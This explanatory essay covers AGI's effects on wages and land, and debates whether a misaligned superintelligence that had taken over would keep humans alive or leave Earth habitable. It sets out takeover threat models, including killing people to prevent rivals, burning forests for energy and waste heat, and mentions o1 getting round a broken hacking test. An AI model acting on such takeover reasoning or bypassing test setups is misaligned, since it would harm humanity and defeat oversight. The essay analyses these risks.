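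He concludes that machines will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If only people did some essential task, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew, and growth would stall. Machines therefore have to do it as well, even though comparative advantage might seem to suggest that each side should specialise. In the earlier example, too, the machine still made most of the shirts. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because automating it would use compute that is worth more elsewhere.

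In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the total amount of compute, H is the compute machines would need to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Under this formula, losing those workers would reduce output only by their own contribution, whereas today it would halt most industries.

Someone whose work would take five units of compute to replace earns 5 × A. People who still do supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise their jobs would be automated. Wages therefore stop rising once machines can do all the bottleneck work and A has settled, even though the economy keeps growing with Q.

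Labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). That share is about 60% now. It would fall to 1% if Q grew to 99 times H, and would approach zero if Q kept growing. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed", which gives the paper its title. People could have paid work in such a world without anyone depending on it.

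Workers' share of income could shrink without their pay falling. Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than in an economy without AGI. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce as much as people did before, so a competitive economy would have to pay them at least that much to stay. Some individuals could still lose, especially those with rare skills that machines had just learned.

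Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if anything besides compute and labour is scarce. The zone would need land, energy and tools, and the AGI economy could outbid it for all three. He replies that people's combined income from wages and land would still rise because people own the land, but this is less reassuring for tenants than for landowners.

In *Discussion*, their formal response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has none, but today's workers already gain from partial automation and could lose some of those gains. Thompson and colleagues also warn that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to stop paying people what their work is worth.

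Restrepo's conclusions also depend on compute growing without limit. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* argues that labour's share of income disappears only if investment in machines stays profitable no matter how many machines already exist. Rapid progress could make that investment unprofitable, because chips would become obsolete before they had earned back their price. If investors stopped adding chips, labour would keep a larger share, although wages could still be low.

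*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) uses a model to find that automation raises the rent on fixed resources such as land only when it lowers real spending on automated goods. Suppose a household spends $60 on machine-made goods and $40 on rent, and the goods become 90% cheaper. If it buys twice as many, it spends $12 on goods and has $88 for rent, so landlords can charge more. If it buys so many new goods that its total spending on goods rises to $80, it has only $20 left for rent. Machines that needed land for data centres would push rents up in either case.

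None of these calculations includes the trouble of employing people. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin read Restrepo's model as a formal version of the question of whether an AGI would keep humans around to trade with, as we might trade with ants. Ants could clean our pipes if we were able to explain the job to them. An AI could explain a job to us, but Patel points out that people would be hard to fit into a production process whose other workers thought thousands of times faster. In the earlier example, the person saves the machine a tenth of a day. If the machine spent longer than that giving instructions and checking the stitching, the person wouldn't be worth hiring even if they worked for free.

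### What happened to the horses

Working horses were valuable until machines did their main job better. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull as well as ever, and pulling was still what they did best, but tractors and trucks did it for less than it cost to keep a horse. As the animals died or went to slaughter, their owners replaced them with engines.

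Smith argues that feeding horses wasn't the main problem, since food was getting cheaper. Horses also took up city land for stables and needed people to look after them, and owners could make more money by using that land and labour for something else. He sees the same danger in AI competing with people for energy.

What happened to horses shows that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living, but it is a poor forecast for people because horses owned nothing. When a horse's work became worth less than its upkeep, its owner had little reason to pay the difference. A person with savings or land can live without a wage.

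Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people will have investments and other income. Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in automation, but they are right that people with low wages aren't necessarily poor. Billions of people own very little, though, so their income would have to come from governments or charity.

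Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people in democracies can vote, so they could tax the owners of AI and share out the money. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel that he worries about people relying on a government payment, because whoever was in power could stop it. He sees an advantage in giving everyone shares that they legally own, though it is hard to know which companies to choose.

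Property and votes protect people only while someone enforces the rules. A misaligned AI that had taken control could ignore both. Smith's argument also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that AI might demand ownership of itself.

### Work that people value because a person does it

Customers sometimes want a person to do the work. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where customers pay partly for human involvement. A machine can't fully replace a singer for an audience that wants to hear a human sing, whereas a tractor can replace a horse because customers don't care what pulled the plough.

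Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they bid much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned that there were 500 copies, bids for the human print fell a lot, but bids for the AI print did not change. He thinks the single human print gave buyers a sense of connection with the artist. If so, human work may keep its premium only while it is exclusive, which would make it hard to employ billions of people this way.

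The relational sector could include jobs more ordinary than singing. Imas suggests that AI could do the rest of a doctor's work while patients paid extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. *What will be scarce?*, MIT FutureTech's version of the essay, cites Starbucks, which has rolled back automation and hired more baristas for each shop. That is weak evidence about AGI, since today's machines may be bad at running a café. Imas says economists still lack the data to know which jobs belong in this sector or how much customers would pay to keep a person in them.

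Even rich people who like human company may spend most of their money on other things. Trammell imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago asking what people would buy once machines had made everything cheap. The economist might have predicted that people would soon have enough yurts, yogurt and transport, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he isn't certain.

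Demand for human work also depends on who has the money. People who always want more machines will save and invest more than those who are satisfied, so they will probably end up with most of the wealth. AI systems with money of their own might not want human services at all. Imas said he saw "no reason" to expect a fully autonomous AI to prefer dealing with humans.

If machines controlled most resources, money would drain out of the human economy. Suppose people spent 30% of their income on each other's work and 70% on goods from machine-owned businesses, and the machines bought nothing from people. Of every $100 that people received from property or welfare, they would spend $30 on each other's work. Those who earned that $30 would spend $9 of it on other people's work, and so on, for a total of about $43 in wages. These wages would end if the income from property and welfare stopped.

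People could try to avoid this by trading only among themselves, as in Restrepo's zone without AI. They would still want each other's songs and haircuts, but they would also need enough land to grow their own food. An AI that cared about them might let them keep that land, or pay them to sing even though it didn't enjoy music. Their living would then depend on its goodwill, because the market value of their work would not support them.

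## Would machines that did not need humans leave Earth habitable?

Suppose a misaligned superintelligence has robots, chip plants and power stations that it can repair and multiply without us. If it can build a sunshade, it doesn't need forests to keep the planet cool, although Lovelock thought machines would need them. It might still leave Earth alone, depending on how much it would gain by using Earth and whether it had any reason to give up that gain.

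### The price of Earth's sunlight

Some people who want AI to advance faster argue that the Solar System is so big that a superintelligence wouldn't bother with Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered them in 2024 by working out how much sunlight is at stake. Earth blocks sunlight like a disc of radius R, which is 6,371 kilometres. By the time the light gets here, it has spread over a sphere whose radius d is Earth's distance from the Sun, 149.6 million kilometres. Earth therefore catches this fraction of the Sun's output:

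πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, or 174,000 terawatts. Machines that surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm would have to give up that share of their energy to leave Earth its sunlight.

The optimists find such a small fraction reassuring. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion, and gets $77. Arnault won't send $77 to a stranger just because he can afford to. Readers objected that Arnault gives millions to charity. Yudkowsky hadn't denied that, but was arguing that Arnault spends money on what he wants, however rich he is, so even a gift that costs him almost nothing needs a motive.

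He also doubts that people could buy the sunlight. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that what we made with the sunlight would be worth more to the machines than what they could make with it themselves.

The machines may have to give up more sunlight than the $77 comparison implies. The Sun is much wider than Earth, so a gap in the swarm would have to be wide enough for light from the Sun's whole face to reach Earth. At Mercury's distance, the gap would be about 860,000 kilometres across and would let out 14 millionths of the Sun's light, some 30,000 times as much as Earth catches. Arnault's equivalent gift would be $2.3 million. However, more collectors further out could catch most of the light that missed Earth, and either way the machines would keep more than 99.99% of their energy.

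Yudkowsky's argument assumes that at least one superintelligence would want nearly all the Sun's light. He thinks companies won't settle for an easygoing AI, because a harder-working one would make more money. His example of a hard-working AI is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. During a hacking test, the program o1 was supposed to attack failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and read out the answer. This is fairly weak evidence, since trying hard to finish a test isn't the same as wanting unlimited energy. His better argument is that an AI might have a hundred goals, and it would always want more energy if that helped even one of them.

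### Fuel, rivals and a head start

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could use both the Sun and the living world for energy. Forests are fuel that is already available. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

That is roughly right for land. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release around 2 × 10²² joules, about as much energy as the land receives from sunlight in eight days. That would meet humanity's present energy use for about 33 years, so an AI starting out with today's industry might want it. But the world's coal reserves hold roughly as much energy and are far easier to collect. An AI with a finished Dyson swarm would have no use for either, because the Sun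 gives out that much energy every 50 microseconds.

Soares thinks even a small boost could matter because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so an AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible would want to start early. A signal sent today could eventually reach anything within about 16.5 billion light-years, and that radius shrinks by about one light-year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, a year's delay shrinks the reachable volume by about one part in 5.5 billion.

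An AI might have to give up a few galaxies to leave Earth's forests standing. It would burn every forest to get those galaxies if they were all it cared about, but it might not if it cared even slightly about forests.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this kind of objection in a comment under Soares's post. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought keeping Earth livable would slow the AI by something like a month rather than a year. By the calculation above, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 65 billion, which falls within his range.

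Soares also thinks an AI would kill us to prevent competition, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field, replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to each human without using many more resources than it takes to keep the human alive. That seems right for an AI that has already taken control. Before then, though, an AI might be too weak to guard people and might find it easier to kill them.

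If the machines did build a swarm without a gap for Earth, Earth's average temperature might stay above freezing, although Soares expects the planet to freeze. Collectors have to shed their waste heat, and a swarm inside Earth's orbit that radiated equally in all directions would send Earth as much power as the Sun does now, but as infrared. Plants would still die because they can't live on infrared. People with a power supply and enough lamps could grow food indoors, so some might survive after the forests died.

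### How much heat industry can add

Machines with no use for Earth's sunlight or forests could still make it uninhabitable. Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a much more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm. Even if the machines burned no coal or oil, their waste heat would warm the planet.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or about 19 terawatts on average. Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, or 121,000 terawatts in all. Human energy use is therefore about 0.016% of absorbed sunlight.

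A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin. For small changes, this gives a simple rule:

ΔT ÷ T = ¼ × ΔF ÷ F

F is the absorbed sunlight, ΔF is the added heat, T is Earth's average surface temperature of 288 kelvin and ΔT is the warming. Extra heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight raises the temperature by a quarter of 1%, or about 0.7 °C. The table shows what happens if energy use keeps doubling and all of it adds heat. The last column is based on growth of 1.7% a year, the 2025 rate, which doubles energy use about every 41 years.

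| Doublings | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Year, at 1.7% growth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 19 | 0.016% | 0.01 °C | 2025 |
| 3 | 152 | 0.13% | 0.1 °C | 2148 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1% | 0.7 °C | 2272 |
| 9 | 9,700 | 8% | 5.8 °C | 2395 |
| 10 | 19,500 | 16% | 11.5 °C | 2436 |

Waste heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight after six doublings and 10% after a little more than nine, in about 2408. The warming at 10% would be about 7 °C. The International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* gives a lower growth rate of 1.3%, at which waste heat would reach 1% about 75 years later.

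Machines might grow much faster. The designers of the lunar factory imagined industry that doubled every year. If energy use on Earth did the same, it would rise from today's level to 1% of absorbed sunlight in six years and to 10% in just over nine. Warming would go from barely noticeable to catastrophic in about three years.

The real warming would probably be greater, because the air would hold more water vapour and melting ice would uncover darker ground. If these feedbacks amplified waste heat as much as they seem to amplify the warming from carbon dioxide, the temperatures in the table would be about two and a half times higher.

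Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, study the same problem for any planet with a growing technological civilisation. Their formula, which is almost the same as the one above, gives 0.36 °C of warming for industrial regions in 2100, while detailed climate simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula's estimate is a little low, but it is close enough for a problem in which the heat keeps doubling.

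Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 6 °C of rapid warming might be enough to make global biodiversity collapse, and that 12 °C could make large parts of Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. The ninth and tenth doublings of energy use would bring roughly that much warming. At about 42 °C, which would take about two more doublings, water vapour would rise high enough for the planet to start losing its oceans to space. Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grew by about 1% a year would make its planet uninhabitable in less than a thousand years.

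A solar panel on the ground adds less heat to the planet than it absorbs, because most of the light that hits it would have warmed the planet anyway. The panel turns some of that light into electricity, which becomes heat when someone uses it. The extra heat comes only from light that the ground would have reflected into space. If the ground reflected 30% of the light and the panel reflected none, each joule the panel absorbed would add 0.3 joules of heat, whereas each joule from nuclear fuel adds a full joule.

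The advantage shrinks with real panels. A panel that converts a fifth of its light must absorb five joules to make one joule of electricity, so it adds 1.5 joules of heat. A nuclear power station adds about three joules for the same electricity. Panels floating on the sea would add very little, because water is already nearly as dark as they are.

Solar power on the ground is also limited. Perfect black panels covering the entire planet would supply about 174,000 terawatts, but they would warm it by around 27 °C and leave no light for plants. Machines that needed more power would have to use nuclear energy or beam energy down from space, and all of it would add heat. They could cancel the warming with a sunshade. Offsetting waste heat equal to 10% of absorbed sunlight would mean blocking about 10% of the light, which would take roughly 110 million tonnes of the discs Roger Angel proposed.

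Machines in orbit can radiate their heat into space, so a growing industry would have good reason to move there. But chips can work at temperatures that would kill a forest, so Earth might become too hot for people long before it became too hot for machines. To keep Earth habitable, an AI would have to move its industry off the planet, or shade the planet, before the heat threatened its own equipment.

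### Would slight kindness be enough?

Christiano argues that because sparing Earth would use so little of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference could decide whether it does. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting nature, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks goals form messily, so few minds would care only about their main project. Even so, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mainly because AIs might fight each other, kill people while seizing power, or want something incompatible with our survival.

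In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, so the chance that it exists and works is about 70%. After also accounting for stronger motives, deaths during the takeover, and AIs that actively want to kill people, he expects a takeover to kill about half of all people and puts the chance of extinction at 25%.

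Soares also considers motives other than kindness for keeping humans alive. The AI might later meet aliens who cared about us and would pay to find us alive. It might also worry that it was in a simulation run by someone who wanted to see how it treated weaker beings. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell records of human brains to aliens, but he regards some of the more exotic kinds of trade as "mumbojumbo".

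A slightly kind AI might still fail to protect Earth if it were impatient. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of all it hoped to gain by nearly 1%. That is about 500 million times the share of galaxies that the delay would put out of its reach. Rivalry could have the same effect as impatience. If several AIs were racing for the Solar System, one that stopped to protect Earth might lose nearly everything to the others, unless they all agreed to wait.

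Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and speculative, and his numbers depend heavily on judgement. A reader who found Redwood Research's basic argument reasonable put the chance that AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10 to 15%, while Greenblatt had said 85%. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either fairly few deaths or complete extinction, and considers outcomes in between less likely. He thinks people would fight back, so industrial growth would be unlikely to kill them incidentally unless they had lost all power almost at once.

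Soares's main reply is that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intended. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about sunlight. He asks why we would need the Solar System to be large if engineers could make an AI care about us. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

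Getting an AI to care about humans a little may be as hard as getting it to care a lot, if the difficulty is in making it care about the right thing. An AI that slightly valued smiling faces, for example, might use a trillionth of its resources to make smiling dolls. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation and discard the humans.

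But if the difficulty is that the AI's other goals would outweigh ours, getting it to care a little should be far easier than getting it to care a lot. Christiano imagines an AI that slightly prefers to let weaker beings have what they want. It wouldn't need a theory of human values, because it could ask us. This is a good answer to the worry about dolls, but it doesn't show that training would produce that preference.

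One reader asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of cruelty. He replied that an AI gains little from spite during training, whereas spite could have helped our ancestors. That makes cruelty less likely than kindness but doesn't rule it out, and acting on a small amount of cruelty could take as few resources as acting on a small amount of kindness. Neither side can settle the matter by experiment, since nobody has trained an AI that could take over the Solar System and observed what it did with the resources it could easily spare.

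### Would a curious AI find people interesting?

Elon Musk hopes that an AI's curiosity would protect us. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and seek the truth (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He said such an AI would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", and he doubted that all the other planets, moons and asteroids together were as interesting as we are.

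Musk developed the argument in a 2026 interview with Patel. He said that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to know what became of humanity, and it couldn't find out if it had killed everyone. Patel objected that people might be less interesting than whatever the AI could make from the same atoms. Musk replied that by wiping out humanity the AI would gain only a tiny number of extra robots, all much the same, and would lose all the information that humanity contains.

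That reply is better than it may sound, because an AI that valued variety might keep humans even if it found robots more interesting on the whole. A collector with a million copies of one stamp would give up a few of them for a stamp he didn't have. Patel suggested that an AI could make a million kinds of robot and still leave people on Earth. Musk didn't claim that people would be in charge, and he called his predictions "only probabilities".

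*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, disputes the first step. Chess programs win without a human player's dedication, so a superintelligence might do excellent science without anything like human curiosity. If it did value interesting things, it could probably design minds it found more interesting than ours. If it valued us as history, it might keep our brains in amber, or just a digital record of where our atoms used to be.

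The biggest problem for Musk's argument that a curious AI would preserve humanity is that the AI could keep a record of people instead. Once it had learned what people are like now, it would no longer be curious about that. It would stay curious for longer about what they will do next, but it could find out by studying a few thousand people, or simulated ones. It might also experiment on people. Musk points out that humans have set up protected areas for chimpanzees although we could exterminate them. But scientists who were curious about chimpanzees also kept hundreds of them in laboratories, and wild chimpanzees are still endangered because people cut down their forests for reasons unrelated to chimpanzees.

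Musk also says that Mars is boring because it is "a bunch of rocks", while Earth is much more interesting. If so, a curious AI has a reason to protect rainforests and coral reefs, which contain millions of species that nobody has described. It might protect them from people, just as an ecologist who wants to see how a forest develops undisturbed usually keeps loggers out.

### People, forests and enclosures

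The arguments for survival cover several different outcomes. An AI could save some people while destroying the wild biosphere, keep the biosphere and kill the people, or preserve a few people and other organisms in an enclosure. Redwood Research notes that an AI with a very small motive to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter.

Greenblatt ranks the options by how much of the AI's eventual resources each would use. Preserving Earth would use the most, though he still puts it below a billionth. Keeping people alive elsewhere would use less, and keeping them as uploads, or digital copies of their minds, would use the least, perhaps a trillionth or less. An AI that cared only slightly about humans might settle for the first option that satisfied it.

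Saving people would take far less energy and material than saving Earth. If crops turned 1% of their light into food, feeding eight billion people would take about 80 terawatts of light, less than a two-thousandth of what Earth catches. Housing them in orbit, with 1,000 square metres each and the ten tonnes of shielding per square metre discussed earlier, would take about 80 trillion tonnes of material, or roughly one part in 75 million of Earth's mass. An AI whose goals were to use Earth's metal and keep everyone alive could move everyone into orbit and use nearly the whole planet.

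People might be comfortable in such habitats, but most wild species would have no place there. Biosphere 2 needed oxygen from outside to support eight people, and it contained only small samples of a rainforest and a coral reef. A superintelligence could surely build something better, but preserving an ocean full of whales, or a forest that changes over thousands of years, would still take far more resources than feeding humanity.

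Even an AI that wanted the human species to continue might keep only a few thousand of us, much as a botanical garden keeps plants, and let the rest die. Aliens who wanted to study humans might accept copies. In what *If Anyone Builds It* calls the most plausible story in which humans continue at all, machines record human minds and sell the record to aliens, who run the copies in a kind of zoo. It would then be debatable whether everyone had died.

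The kindness towards existing people that Christiano describes would protect the most. If an AI gave real weight to what people wanted, it would keep nearly everyone alive, and many of them would also ask it to spare Earth. But it might care more about our survival than about our wish to stay here, and offer us homes in orbit as compensation for the planet. Concern for wild animals could go wrong too. Soares suggests that people who preserved nature might also redesign it to end animal suffering, and an AI could similarly preserve us but change us.

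Greenblatt counts people who willingly become uploads as alive, even if nothing else on the planet is, so his 25% chance of extinction doesn't mean a 75% chance of a living Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares think even that kind of survival is very unlikely. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* (If Anyone Builds It), they say their book's title isn't a claim of complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just save him.

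A machine's reasons to fear people would be different from its reasons to use Earth's resources. If it worried about a rival superintelligence, it would want to remove the engineers who could build one, but other animals would pose no such threat. If it also had no use for Earth's metal or the sunlight that reaches Earth, it might kill everyone and leave a planet where forests grew back over the cities.
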